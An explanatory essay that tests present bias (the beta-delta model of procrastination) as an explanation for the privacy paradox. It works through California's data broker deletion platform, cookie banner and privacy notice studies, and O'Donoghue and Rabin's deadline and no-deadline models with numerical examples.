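# Present bias and procrastination as an explanation for people failing to protect their own privacy

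## Why people who value privacy may leave it unprotected, and what present bias is

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to immediate drawbacks and rewards compared with all later ones. Economists use it to explain why people put off exercise, saving and paperwork. Some also use it to explain why people who say they want more privacy do so little to get it. Protecting privacy takes effort now but brings benefits later, so people keep putting it off.

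Suppose Ruth, who lives in California, hears that she can tell every registered data broker in the state to delete what it holds on her. (A data broker is a company that collects and sells personal information, usually about people who have never dealt with it.) She needs to make only one request, on a state website called the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform, and this takes less than ten minutes, according to *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026), a release from CalPrivacy, the state's privacy agency. Ruth dislikes the idea of strangers trading her address and phone number, and she decides to sign up at the weekend. A year later she has not done it, although she has learned nothing that would change her mind and still intends to do it, probably this weekend.

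*The Fine Print* (Tobin, 2026) quotes the agency's figure of over 600,000 Californians using the platform by November 2026. California has about 39 million residents, but these numbers don't show how many of those who don't use the platform are like Ruth and how many have never heard of it or do not care about it.

### The privacy paradox

Researchers call the reported gap between people's stated concern for privacy and their behaviour the privacy paradox. In March 2026, Australia's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), surveyed 1,504 adults for its *Australian Community Attitudes to Privacy Survey* (2026). Of these, 93% said that protecting their personal information was important to them, but 69% always or often agreed to privacy policies without reading most or all of the text. About 45% knew that they could ask an organisation for the data it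 held on them, and 11% had done so.

*The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026) examines actual behaviour rather than self-reports. It describes a field experiment run during the launch of digital wallets (software for holding digital currency) to thousands of MIT students. Students who said they cared about privacy readily gave up private data for small incentives, for a little convenience, or after reading reassuring but irrelevant information. Even the random order in which the wallets were listed affected which one students chose, often against their stated preferences.

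The students took something pleasant now and accepted a possible later cost, so handing over their data was an immediate-reward act. Ruth faces an immediate-cost act, in which she fills in a dull form now so that fewer strangers hold her details later. Present bias can produce both kinds of behaviour, because in each case people give too much weight to what happens today.

The legal scholar Daniel Solove argues that there is no paradox, because people's general attitude to privacy and their decision about one particular piece of data are different things, and a mismatch between them is not a contradiction. Pew Research Center notes that among those who do see a gap, some attribute it to convenience and others to resignation. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) reports that present bias is a widespread explanation in the experimental literature, but rejects it in favour of people's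 uncertainty about what will happen to their data.

### Present bias and the β-δ formula

The standard illustration of present bias comes from the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999). A person has to do an unpleasant job and can choose between seven hours of it on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. If asked on 1 February, she will almost certainly choose the seven hours. If asked again on the morning of 1 April, with nothing changed except the date, she will tend to put the work off and do the eight hours.

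Let β (beta) be the weight, between 0 and 1, that she puts on everything later than now. In February both dates are in the future, so she compares 7β with 8β and prefers the seven hours whatever β is. On 1 April the seven hours count in full, but the eight hours are still weighted by β. She now compares 7 with 8β, and puts the job off if β is below 7/8. She waits if β is 0.8, because the later job feels like 6.4 hours, but does the job now if β is 0.9, because the later job feels like 7.2.

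Ordinary impatience cannot produce this reversal. Economists usually describe impatience with a discount factor δ (delta), which reduces value by the same proportion for each period of delay. A person with a low enough δ would prefer eight hours on 15 April, but she would have preferred them in February too, because the two dates are fourteen days apart whenever she chooses. She would also have to be implausibly impatient, with a daily δ below about 0.9905, which means valuing something a year away at around 3% of its worth today.

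The two weights together give the β-δ formula. If uₜ stands for how well off she is in period t, her total as she sees it in that period is

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …)

She gives the present full weight, multiplies the value of each later period by δ for every period it lies ahead, and then multiplies all later periods once more by β because they are not the present. If β is 1, only ordinary impatience is left. If β is ½ and δ is 1, the weights are 1, ½, ½, ½ and so on, so she is very impatient when choosing between today and tomorrow but perfectly patient when choosing between next week and next year.

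In *Now or Later?*, a talk on procrastination, Crawford (2014) lists sentences that a person without present bias (β = 1) would never say, such as "Next weekend, I'll send in this rebate form." He points out that the errors all go in the same direction, and that people seldom plan to watch more television next year. He adds that the passage of time alone does not change how a person without present bias ranks her plans, but new information can change what she chooses. Someone who meant to delete an account and keeps it after learning that the company has stopped selling data has not shown present bias.

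The formula predates its use for procrastination. In 1956, Robert Strotz examined preferences that shift as time passes. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak wrote down the β-δ weights in 1968 to study how much each generation saves when it cares about later ones. George Akerlof used essentially the same preferences to analyse procrastination in 1991, though he described them as a kind of illusion in which today's costs seem larger than they should because they are so vivid. Then Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), put the weights into a model of household saving and showed that such a consumer has a reason to restrict her own later choices, for instance by keeping her money in an asset that she cannot sell at once. An arrangement that limits or penalises a person's own later choices is called a commitment device. O'Donoghue and Rabin coined the term "present-biased preferences",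 but much of the privacy literature still calls the same thing hyperbolic discounting.

### Does she see it coming?

Two people with the same β can differ in what they expect of themselves. Crawford's example about exercise also fits Ruth's form. Suppose the trouble of the form is 6 and its total later benefit is 8, with β = ½ and δ = 1. Doing it tonight is worth −6 + ½ × 8 = −2 to her, so she leaves it. Tonight, she values doing it tomorrow at ½ × (−6 + 8) = +1, so she sincerely favours doing it then. When tomorrow comes, doing it that evening is worth −2 again.

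What she believes about tomorrow evening depends on β̂ (beta-hat), the β that she thinks she will have in the future.

| Type of person | Her actual β | The β̂ she expects | With the form in front of her tonight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-consistent | 1 | 1 | Fills it in, since 8 is more than 6 |
| Naive | below 1 | 1 | Leaves it, certain that she will do it tomorrow |
| Sophisticated | below 1 | equal to β | Leaves it, and knows that tomorrow she will feel the same |
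| Partially naive | below 1 | between β and 1 | Leaves it, expecting some reluctance tomorrow but less than she will feel |

The naive and the sophisticated person have the same preferences and, with these numbers, both leave the form blank. Only the sophisticated one has a reason to want a commitment device, such as asking a friend to sit beside her on Saturday until she has finished, because the naive one doesn't foresee that she will put it off. Foresight can also change what a person does without outside help. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that, in their model of a job that a person must do exactly once, the sophisticated person never does it later than the naive one with the same β, because she knows what waiting will lead to. Ruth, however, doesn't have to fill in the form at all, so she can leave it blank forever.

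O'Donoghue and Rabin doubted that people are either fully aware or fully unaware of their own present bias. They took the existence of alcohol clinics and Christmas savings clubs as a sign that some people know their weakness. They took smokers who keep failing to quit while predicting that they will succeed tomorrow as a sign that people underestimate it. In 2001 they formally modeled partial naivety, in which people know they have the bias but underestimate its strength.

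### When not acting counts as a failure

Leaving the form blank is a mistake only by some standard, usually Ruth's own long-run preferences. These are how she ranks her options when none of them is immediate. O'Donoghue and Rabin define them by imagining an earlier period in which she has nothing to decide and weighs all later periods equally. From that standpoint, filling in the form is worth 8 − 6 = 2, so she should do it. They define procrastination as waiting when long-run preferences favour acting now.

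A person who does not mind the data use is therefore not procrastinating when she leaves the form alone. If the benefit to her is 4 and the trouble is 6, the form is worth −2 even from the long-run standpoint, and leaving it alone is the right decision. Some people clearly are in this position. In OAIC's survey, 47% said that if they had to see advertisements they would prefer targeted ones, and the same share thought it fair enough to share some personal information in return for a service. A person can also tell a pollster that privacy is important without thinking it worth ten minutes on a Saturday. The answers of the 39% who agreed that protecting the privacy of their data was too much effort are harder to interpret. They could have weighed it up and decided that the trouble exceeds the benefit, but the task could equally look that way to someone with a low β on the day it falls due.

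This standard is open to dispute, and O'Donoghue and Rabin concede that such comparisons are "in principle problematic". In their model, a person's preferences at different times conflict, so a change in her behaviour may be better by her preferences at one time and worse by her preferences at another. It is unclear why Ruth's preferences on a calm day in February should override those she has when she is tired on Saturday night. A more cautious rule counts one course as better only if it is at least as good by her preferences at every time. But that rule is close to useless here. If Ruth fills in the form on a given Saturday, she is better off as judged from every earlier and later day, and worse off only as judged that evening, yet that one exception means the rule cannot count filling in the form as better. O'Donoghue and Rabin reject the rule for that reason.

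Crawford illustrates the disagreement with an experiment on 13 people who had long been addicted to heroin and were taking buprenorphine, a medicine that reduces craving. Just after their regular dose, participants valued an extra dose at $50 if it came that day and $35 if it came five days later. When they were due for a dose, the figures were $75 and $60. Asked what the extra dose is really worth, most behavioural economists would answer $35, Crawford says, because a person gives that value ahead of time and free of craving. Behavioural libertarians object that this denies the rights of the person who is choosing now. Many other economists would refuse to answer because they think the question has no meaning for somebody with irrational biases. Crawford does not fully side with any of them, but he reminds his audience that economists were the ones "who got to define 'bias' here".

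The long-run standpoint has a further weakness when applied to privacy. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe it as what a person would wish for her future behaviour if she were fully informed, and hardly anyone is fully informed about what companies do with their data. In the OAIC's survey, 61% said they did not understand what organisations did with the information they collected. Ruth may not know whether the form is worth 8 to her, or 4, or 40. The long-run standpoint is still the best standard available, because it relies on a person's own wishes, but anyone who uses it has to ask what she knew when she formed them.

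### What a judge of the explanation has to find out

Anyone who wants to put a blank form down to present bias needs answers to these questions, roughly in this order:

1. What does the task cost, on which day, and when does the benefit arrive? One ten-minute request differs a good deal from a setting that a person has to change again on every device.
2. Given those costs and benefits, would someone with present bias put the task off at all, and would she do so for a weekend or for years?
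3. Does the answer survive when the numbers fit privacy, where the benefit is often small, late and hard to see?
4. Do real people have a low enough β, and do they misjudge it badly enough?
5. Could something else account for the inaction? She may never have heard of the form, or may not believe that it works, or may not care.
6. When researchers have tested actual privacy choices, did they find the marks of present bias or those of a rival cause?
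7. What would help her? A deadline may rescue a person who keeps postponing, but it does nothing for one who sees no point in the task.
8. How much of the gap between concern and behaviour remains for present bias to explain, after the other causes?

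## Opting out, reading notices and changing settings: what each costs and when it pays off

How long a person with present bias can put off a privacy task depends partly on whether it has a deadline. The total effort depends on whether she has to do it only once. Ruth's ten minutes cover several hundred companies, whereas she has to answer a cookie banner again on the next website.

### Opting out and asking for deletion

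Ruth's form is about the easiest request of its kind. According to The Markup's *How Californians can use a new state website* (2026), she has to give her name, email address, phone number and zip code. She can also add her phone's advertising ID or her car's identification number, which helps brokers find more of her data, but she has to look these up first. Another state agency checks that she lives in California. CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) explains that the deletion platform does not keep what she typed for that check, so she may have to enter and verify her phone number and email address again. Her request then goes to over 650 brokers, who have up to 90 days to report back. They must also process requests every 45 days, so she does not have to submit another one if a broker gets her details again.

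Brokers had to start processing deletion requests on 1 August 2026. By early October, 99% of the people who signed up had their data deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by more than 100. But Ruth would see only a list of brokers marked "deleted", "exempt" or "record not found". The benefit is that harms such as a scam call or a stranger finding her address don't happen, and she will never know which of them the form prevented.

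The platform opened on 1 January 2026, seven months before brokers had to act on any request, so signing up in January gave much the same protection, from much the same date, as signing up on 31 July. Until August, the only drawback to waiting was that Ruth might forget, so by O'Donoghue and Rabin's definition she was not yet procrastinating. Since August, her address has stayed on sale for each week she has delayed.

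If many people had been sensibly waiting for August, sign-ups should have jumped around then. CalPrivacy's director told Bloomberg Government that at least 300,000 people had signed up by mid-May (*Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests*, 2026), and the total had passed 550,000 by the start of October. Sign-ups averaged about 15,000 a week until mid-May and 13,000 a week afterwards, with no sign of a jump. The comparison is rough, because these averages could hide a short burst. The agency's $7.9 million advertising contract was also due to end in June, which may have reduced later sign-ups.

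Before the platform existed, a Californian had to contact each broker separately. Gueorguieva, King and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Without Remedy*, examined the request pages of 250 of the 522 brokers then registered and estimated that 43% of all 522 made people enter the same information in several forms. An estimated 37% demanded proof of identity for requests where California law forbids it, and a tenth had broken links or dead contact details. About a fifth used a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block automated programs, and one broker required eight in a row before accepting an opt-out. At five minutes each, which is probably optimistic, contacting today's 650 brokers separately would take about 54 hours.

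It is also unclear what those hours would have achieved. van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues (2025) manually asked all 543 brokers on the state's list for the data each one held. Over 40% never replied, and those that did asked for more personal information. The right to see one's data is separate from the right to delete it, but a person who gets no reply to one request has little reason to expect much from the next. People who gave up after a few brokers may have been right that continuing was not worth the effort.

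Few people seem to have tried. Among brokers that published their figures for 2024, the median received 3,268 requests of all kinds, according to Gueorguieva and colleagues. In the 2026 registry, 145 of about 570 brokers reported no deletion requests and another 130 reported fewer than 100. These figures count requests, not people, and some of the largest totals come from bulk senders. The location-data company Cuebiq told Bloomberg Government that its total of 26 million deletion requests included some passed on by partners. The low totals are not clear evidence of delay either, since people can't put off writing to a company they have never heard of.

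At companies that people do know, opt-outs far outnumber deletion requests, which seems to show how much the effort of making a request matters. In its 2025 figures, Wells Fargo reported 435,500 opt-outs from the sale or sharing of data and 326 deletion requests. It took one day on average to close an opt-out and nine to close a deletion request. Paramount's *CCPA Metrics 2025* lists 9,456 opt-outs, completed within hours, and 479 deletion requests, which took ten days. A company may ask for proof of identity before it deletes anything, whereas an opt-out should need none. But the two requests also do different things, and a bank customer who dislikes advertising still wants the bank to keep her records. A browser can also send opt-outs automatically, without the person making a decision each time.

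More people asked for deletion when the genetic-testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 and put itself and its customer data up for sale. California's attorney general published instructions telling customers to log in, find the deletion option in the settings and confirm by email. In June the company's interim chief executive told Congress that 1.9 million people, about 15% of its customers, had asked for deletion. By comparison, about 1.5% of Californians had used the state's platform by November 2026. The sale gave 23andMe's customers a rough deadline, which ought to help people who keep postponing. But they also already had an account, had seen the company in the news for weeks, and were deciding about their DNA rather than their phone number. Any of these could account for the difference. Many of the other 85% may have preferred to keep their ancestry results, which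 they would lose by deleting their data.

### Changing a setting

Changing a setting usually takes a few minutes and has no deadline, and the change lasts. The Markup's instructions for blocking tracking on an iPhone have thirteen steps in three parts of the settings menu, and the phone looks no different afterwards.

The setting with the widest reach is Global Privacy Control, a signal from a browser to each website that the user does not want her data sold or shared. Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026), as under the existing rules, it counts as an opt-out with every business she deals with online. The signal covers only the browser or device that sends it, so someone with a phone and a laptop has to set it up on both. It takes effect from the next page she opens, sooner than any other act described here, although she can't see it working.

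*SoK* (2025), a review of research on web tracking, describes adoption of the opt-out signal as still slow, even though people find it useful and usable. The slow adoption is not good evidence of procrastination, because the signal has been hard to get. In December 2024, staff at the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) noted that none of the major browsers had it built in. People had to find and install an extension or change browser, and many people on phones could not install one because Apple's Safari did not accept plugins. California will require browser makers to offer the signal from 1 January 2027, according to *Reducing Friction in the Exercise of Privacy Rights* (Anderson and McCulloh, 2026). Once people only have to find a switch, researchers will be able to infer more from low adoption about those who leave the signal off.

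Even then, the benefit will depend on whether websites obey the signal. The trade publication PPC Land reports that when the firm webXray audited 7,634 popular sites in March 2026, 55% set advertising cookies (small files that let a site or an advertiser recognise a returning browser) despite the signal. Rules that CalPrivacy (2026) proposed on 4 December would require businesses to act on the signal before they load any tracking technology for selling or sharing data. For now, a person who turns the signal on makes the effort today for a benefit that more than half of those sites would partly withhold.

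### When the screen demands an answer

Some privacy choices are hard to put off because they block what a person came to do. Since 2021, apps on Apple's phones have had to ask users for permission before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites, and users have to tap one answer or the other. Consumer Reports' *California Business Groups (Still) Want It To Be Hard* cites estimates that 65% to 93% of users refuse. The range is wide, and Consumer Reports was using it to argue for an opt-out law. But even at the lowest estimate, most people refuse tracking when refusing takes one tap, the same as allowing it. Many of them would presumably never have looked for the setting.

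Cookie banners give a different result. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) recruited American internet users who agreed to install a browser extension. It replaced websites' cookie banners with the researchers' own and carried out people's choices where it could. Participants visited sites the researchers had picked, then browsed freely for a week. On the plainest banner, which gave equal prominence to accepting all cookies, rejecting them and customising the choice, 65% accepted all on the chosen sites and 61% did so in their own browsing.

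The wording may explain part of the gap between phones and banners, since Apple's prompt refers to tracking and a banner refers to cookies. People may also find cookies more useful, because they keep them logged in and remember what is in a shopping basket. Delay doesn't explain the gap, because accepting and rejecting each took one click on the plain banner, so present bias would not lead people to favour either.

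The researchers then hid the "reject" option behind another click. Rejections fell by 17.8 percentage points on the chosen sites and by 9.4 points in people's own browsing, but changing the colours or the order of the options made little difference. In the 2026 version of the study, Lin's *Designing Consent*, the extra click adds about four seconds to a 7.34-second task, an increase of over 50%. At the average American wage of about $36 an hour, four seconds are worth 4 cents. A person without present bias would skip the click if rejecting cookies on that site was worth less than 4 cents to her. With a β of 0.7, she would skip it if the benefit was worth less than about 6 cents. Present bias can therefore explain skipping the click only for people whose benefit falls between those two figures. The others who skipped it either cared very little about that site or did not realise that they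 could still reject.

Closing the banner was the second most common response in people's own browsing. In the follow-up survey, 52.2% thought closing it meant rejecting cookies, although most American websites treat it as acceptance. Someone who makes this mistake believes she has already protected herself, so she has not put anything off and may care a good deal about privacy.

The time spent on banners adds up. Participants visited 54 different websites a week on average. If every one showed a banner, responding would take nearly seven minutes a week, worth about $4, so in a fortnight people would spend longer on banners than Ruth needs for her form. In *Ban Cookie Banners*, the law professor Kate Klonick (2025) calls the clicks repetitive and meaningless and argues that they breed cynicism about consent. The experiment gives only limited support for the idea that repetition wears people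 down. Participants who saw a banner at most every ten minutes made similar choices to those who saw one at most every hour, though a week may be too short to show the effect of years of banners. More than a third of responses to the plain banner were something other than "accept all". Zuiderveen Borgesius's (2015) claim in *Behavioural Sciences and the Regulation of Privacy on the Internet* that people tend to click OK to almost any request on their screens is therefore too strong for a banner with a visible alternative.

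### Reading a notice

In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated that a typical policy took about ten minutes to read. An American who read the policy of every website she visited, once a year, would spend around 201 hours, or five working weeks. The web has changed a lot since then, so the total is now mainly of historical interest, but it showed that people could not realistically read all the policies they were expected to read.

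For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch had 543 students sign up for a made-up social network. A quick-join option let students skip the privacy policy, and 74% used it. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on the policy, which would take about half an hour to read. The terms of service required users to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 98% of the students missed that clause or the one about sharing their data with the National Security Agency.

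It seems unlikely that many of these students were planning to read the policy later. People see a notice while trying to reach something else, and they have little reason to go back once they have clicked "agree." Someone who was postponing the task would return to the policy days or weeks later, or at least say that she meant to. Skipping it also looks sensible from the long-run standpoint. Ten minutes of reading costs $6 in time at the wage used above, and reading is worthwhile only if it changes what the reader does. If one notice in fifty would do that, each change has to be worth at least $300 to her. Most notices are not negotiable, so she can only accept the terms or go without the service.

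California's voters took a similar view in 2020, when they approved a privacy law stating that most consumers never have time to read or understand these policies. Zhao and Shaikh (2026) quote that passage in *Notices & Disclosures*, their slides for CalPrivacy's board, which also include a staff recommendation to put a short summary at the top of each policy. Present bias could still affect a person who sincerely resolves to read notices from now on but skips each new one because she is in a hurry. She would be procrastinating on forming a habit, and surveys that measure only whether people read policies can't distinguish her from people who never intended to read them.

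### Two contrasts: do-not-call lists and discounts

Joining the American do-not-call list is a lot like Ruth's form. A person enters her phone number and email address on a government website and clicks a link to confirm. Telemarketers then have up to 31 days to stop calling, and the registration never expires. This is an immediate-cost act, since the effort comes before the benefit, yet the list held over 250 million numbers by 2024.

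When the do-not-call list opened in June 2003, people registered about ten million numbers in the first four days, although the rules did not take effect until October. They were willing to take a little trouble for a benefit more than three months away. Telemarketing calls are annoying when they happen, so people knew exactly what they wanted to stop and could notice when the calls ended. A data broker's file never interrupts anyone in this way. The response to the list suggests that the size and clarity of a benefit can matter as much as its date, and that a delay alone doesn't keep people from filling in a short form.

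Giving data for a discount brings an immediate reward, as the MIT students' choices did. Cofone describes an experiment in which nearly 90% of participants said they were highly concerned about privacy, and almost 90% agreed to give their full name and address in exchange for a loyalty card. Someone with present bias might take the card even if she would have refused it a month in advance. But the people who took it were not putting anything off, so a reminder or a deadline would not help them.

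Cofone also cites a study of two online shops that differed in how sensitive the information they asked for was. When one shop was cheaper, people tended to buy there even if it asked for more sensitive information. Present bias predicts this, but so does an ordinary preference for lower prices. When the prices were equal, buyers showed no preference between the shops. Present bias can't explain that, because neither shop offered an immediate reward that the other lacked. The buyers either did not notice the difference in what the shops asked for or did not mind it.

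This makes it hard to put a number on the benefit of any privacy task. In another experiment that Cofone reports, people wanted over five times as much money to let their information become public as they would pay to keep it private. For most other goods the ratio is about three. Ruth's form might be worth $8 to her if measured by what she would pay and $40 if measured by what she would accept, and whether she is making a mistake by leaving it blank may depend on which figure is right.

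Giving data for a discount is the only immediate-reward act in the table. Rejecting cookies is an immediate-cost act only when it takes more effort than accepting them. Skipping a notice saves the effort of reading it and also gets a person to the service sooner.

| Act | Cost now | Benefit later | Deadline | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion through California's platform | Under ten minutes, with an identity check | Brokers report within 90 days; hard to notice | None | Once |
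| Opting out broker by broker | Often several forms, sometimes puzzles | Uncertain; many brokers do not reply | None | Every broker |
| Turning on a browser signal | An extension or new browser; from 2027 a built-in setting | From the next page, if the site obeys | None | Every browser or device |
| Rejecting cookies | About 7 seconds, or 11 with an extra click | Less tracking by one site | Has to be answered or closed on the spot | Every site |
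| Reading a notice | About ten minutes | Only if it changes what the reader does | None, but she rarely returns to it | Every service |
| Joining the do-not-call list | A few minutes | Fewer calls within about a month; easy to notice | None | Once per number |
| Giving data for a discount | None; the reward comes now | None; any harm comes later | Often the moment of purchase | Every offer |

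## Working out who puts a task off, and for how long

How long Ruth leaves her form blank depends on her β, on how she expects to behave later, and on whether the form has a deadline. In 1999 O'Donoghue and Rabin analyzed tasks with a deadline, and in 2001 they analyzed tasks that a person can put off forever. Most privacy tasks have no deadline, but the reasoning is easier to follow with one.

### A task with a final date

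In the 1999 model, a person must do a task exactly once within T periods. In each period she either does it or waits, and if she has not done it before the last period, she must do it then. She cannot commit herself in advance, so whenever she waits, her next decision depends on her preferences at that time. O'Donoghue and Rabin set δ at 1 so that ordinary impatience plays no part.

Their example is a person who must write a report for work on one of the next four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The cinema is showing a mediocre film this week, then a good one, then a great one and finally one with Johnny Depp. Missing them would cost her 3, 5, 8 and 13. The reward for the report is the same whenever she writes it, so only the costs differ. Her β is ½.

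A time-consistent person writes the report on the first Saturday and misses the mediocre film. A naive person compares 3 today with 5 next week, which feels like 2.5, so she goes to the cinema and plans to write next Saturday. That day she compares 5 now with 8 a week later, which feels like 4, and goes to the cinema again. In the third week she compares 8 now with 13 later, which feels like 6.5, and puts the report off once more. In the fourth week she has to write it, and she misses the film she most wanted to see.

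A sophisticated person works backwards. She knows that in the third week she would go to the cinema, as the naive person does, so if she hasn't written the report by the end of the second Saturday, she will miss the Depp film. On the second Saturday she therefore compares a loss of 5 with a discounted loss of 6.5 and writes the report. In the first week she expects to do this, so she compares a loss of 3 with a discounted loss of 2.5 and sees the mediocre film. She finishes one week late by the long-run standard and loses 5, while the naive person loses 13.

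A partially naive person can delay as long as a fully naive one, or write earlier than a sophisticated one. Sarver (2024) solves the same example for every value of β̂ in a set of lecture notes, *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*. Someone whose true β is ½ but who believes it is 0.625 or more writes in the fourth week, like a fully naive person. So a person who expects a β of 0.65 gets no benefit from having recognised 70% of her bias. If she believes her β is below 8/13, or about 0.615, she writes in the second week, like a sophisticated person. Between the two values, she writes in the first week, because she expects to shirk on the second Saturday and write on the third, and she prefers a cost of 3 now to a later cost of 8, which she discounts by half to 4.

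### When the reward comes first

Suppose the person instead has one free ticket to use on one of the same four Saturdays. Seeing a film is now an immediate reward, worth 3, 5, 8 or 13. The time-consistent person waits for the Depp film. The naive person also plans to wait, and does so for two weeks. But on the third Saturday she can see a film worth 8 today, and the one worth 13 next week feels worth only 6.5, so she goes a week too soon.

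The sophisticated person goes on the first Saturday and sees the worst of the four films. She knows she would give in during the third week, so waiting in the second week is worth only 4, and she would give in then too and take the 5. Waiting in the first week is therefore worth 2.5, so she takes the 3. O'Donoghue and Rabin call doing something too soon "preproperation".

A shop could set up the same problem by offering $3 off for a customer's data this week, $5 next week, then $8, then $13. She hands over the same data whichever week she agrees, so the later harm is the same for all four choices and only the discounts matter. A customer who knows she always gives in to such offers might as well give in now. The model assumes that she must agree eventually, but a real customer can refuse.

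O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that, in general, a naive person never acts before a time-consistent one when costs are immediate, and never acts after one when rewards are immediate. In both cases, a sophisticated person acts no later than a naive one. Sophistication can therefore reduce delay when costs are immediate, but it can make people act even more prematurely when rewards are.

Foresight can even make a person do a chore too early. In another of their examples, someone has to write a paper over a weekend. The paper is worth 12 if she writes it on Friday night and 18 if she writes it on Saturday or Sunday, and the televised sport she would miss is worth 3, 8 and 13 on the three days. Saturday is best from the long-run standpoint. With β = ½, the naive person writes on Sunday. The sophisticated person foresees that on Saturday she would put it off again, so she writes on Friday to avoid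 writing on Sunday. Someone who opts out as soon as she hears that she can may therefore still have present bias.

The number of chances to act also matters. The economist David Freeman showed that an extra opportunity can make a naive person finish later and a sophisticated person finish earlier, even if neither of them uses it. In the examples above, the naive film-goer would write her report at once if there were no second Saturday, since 3 now is less than half of 8. Without Sunday, the sophisticated student would write her paper on Saturday. A web form that is open at all hours gives a naive person many more chances to wait than an office that opens only on Thursdays.

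A time-consistent person would never change the day she does a task because a day she wasn't going to use was removed. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that for any β below 1, both naive and sophisticated people will do this in some situation. Economists had mostly looked for proof of present bias in the use of commitment devices, which identifies only people who foresee the problem. Checking whether people change their date when a day is added or removed can identify naive people too.

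### How a slight bias becomes expensive

A naive person with a β close to 1 can still lose a great deal by procrastinating. Suppose β is 0.9 and the effort a chore takes grows by 10% every week she leaves it, from 10 units to 11 to 12.1. Doing it next week feels like 9.9 units, so she waits to save a tenth of a unit. Each week both figures are 10% larger, so she waits again. After 24 weeks the chore takes more than 98 units. A sophisticated person with the same β does it this week or next, because she knows that waiting two weeks would feel like 10.9 units, which is more than the 10 it takes now.

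O'Donoghue and Rabin calculate the largest loss present bias can cause when no cost or reward can exceed some amount X. For an immediate-cost act, the sophisticated person loses at most (1−β)/β times X by the long-run standard, which is 11% of X when β is 0.9 and approaches zero as β approaches 1. The naive person can lose almost 2X however slight her bias. In the worst case, she passes up a reward of X that would have cost her almost nothing, and ends up bearing a cost of X for no reward. She can lose this much because she makes many small decisions to delay, each on the false assumption that it is the last, whereas the sophisticated person makes a single decision to delay and knows what will follow from it.

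The results are reversed for acts with immediate rewards. The naive person gives in only once, so a slight bias does her little harm. The sophisticated person can lose almost 2X, because expecting to give in at a later point leads her to give in earlier, and expecting that leads her to give in earlier still.

Some privacy tasks must be done many times, such as opting out of data brokers one by one before California's platform existed. When the model requires several rounds of the same activity, with at most one per period, a naive person facing immediate costs at any point has finished no more rounds than a time-consistent person. Self-knowledge helps less reliably with these repeated tasks, and O'Donoghue and Rabin found cases in which it makes a person delay more and leaves her worse off.

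### A task with no deadline

*Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2001) removes the final date, so a person can do a task in any period or never. This suits Ruth's form much better. Doing the task costs the person c once, on the day she does it, and brings her a benefit v in every period from the next one onward.

If she does it today, she bears c in full and gets a stream of benefits that all lie in the future. The stream adds up to δv/(1−δ), and she weights it by β, so doing the task today is worth

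−c + βδv/(1−δ)

If she does it tomorrow, the cost moves into the future too, and everything slips by a day:

βδ × (−c + δv/(1−δ))

Waiting a day reduces the cost, as she feels it today, from c to βδc, which is a gain of c(1−βδ). It also loses her one day of benefit, tomorrow's, which is worth βδv to her today. Tomorrow therefore looks better than today when

c(1−βδ) > βδv

A person decides whether a task is worth doing by its total benefit, but she decides whether to do it today by how much she would lose by waiting another day. People are especially likely to put off privacy tasks because the benefit often comes in tiny daily amounts over many years.

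O'Donoghue and Rabin distinguish a task that a person delays from one that isn't worth it to her even today. If −c + βδv/(1−δ) is negative, she would rather never do the task than do it today. Since she faces the same choice every day, she never does it, and knowing herself better would not help. Ruth's form was a task of this kind in the earlier example with β = ½. The 2001 article does not call this procrastination, because it uses the word only for never doing a task that one would rather do today than never. By the 1999 definition it is procrastination, since completing the form is worthwhile from the long-run standpoint.

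Take a task with c = $10, for someone with β = 0.9 and a daily δ of 0.9997, which means that she values something a year away at about 90% of its worth today. If she is fully naive, everything turns on the size of the daily benefit:

| Benefit per day | Benefit per year | What a naive person does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.30 cents | Below $1.10 | Never does it, and is right by the long-run standard |
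| 0.30 to 0.33 cents | $1.10 to $1.22 | Never does it; it is worth doing in the long run, but on any given day she would rather skip it for good |
| 0.33 cents to $1.11 | $1.22 to $407 | Never does it, though she would rather do it today than never |
| Above $1.11 | Above $407 | Does it today |

The third row covers nearly every plausible privacy benefit. Under this model, a naive person with a mild present bias would put off forever a task that takes $10 worth of effort and brings her $400 a year.

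The dollars here measure how unpleasant the task is, and she pays no money. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) stress in *Present Bias* that the bias applies to when people feel better or worse, and that a payment usually means less spending on other things later. Paying a company $10 to send the requests for her would therefore hurt less today than $10 worth of form-filling.

### The tolerable delay

Even a person who prefers tomorrow to today will not accept just any wait. Her tolerable delay is the longest wait that she would choose over doing the task today. It is the largest whole number d for which

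βδᵈ × (−c + δv/(1−δ)) > −c + βδv/(1−δ)

Suppose an opt-out takes $10 worth of trouble and is worth 5 cents a day, or about $18 a year, to someone with the same β of 0.9 and δ of 0.9997. Discounted by δ alone, the benefits add up to 0.9997 × 0.05 / 0.0003 = $166.62. Doing it today is worth −10 + 0.9 × 166.62 = $139.96, and doing it tomorrow is worth 0.9 × 0.9997 × (166.62 − 10) ≈ $140.91. Doing it in 23 days is worth $139.99, slightly more than today, but doing it in 24 days is worth $139.94, slightly less, so her tolerable delay is 23 days.

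A simpler calculation gives roughly the same result. Moving the trouble to a later day saves her a tenth of $10, or $1, and each day of waiting costs her a little over 4 cents, so after 23 days the waiting has cost her as much as she saved.

If she is sophisticated, she opts out within 24 days. She can only plan what she would actually do, and in this model such a plan sets a date every 24 days, such as days 10, 34 and 58. On day 10 she knows that if she doesn't opt out then, she will wait another 24 days. That is one day longer than she will tolerate, so she opts out. The first date can be any of the first 24 days, and the model doesn't determine which.

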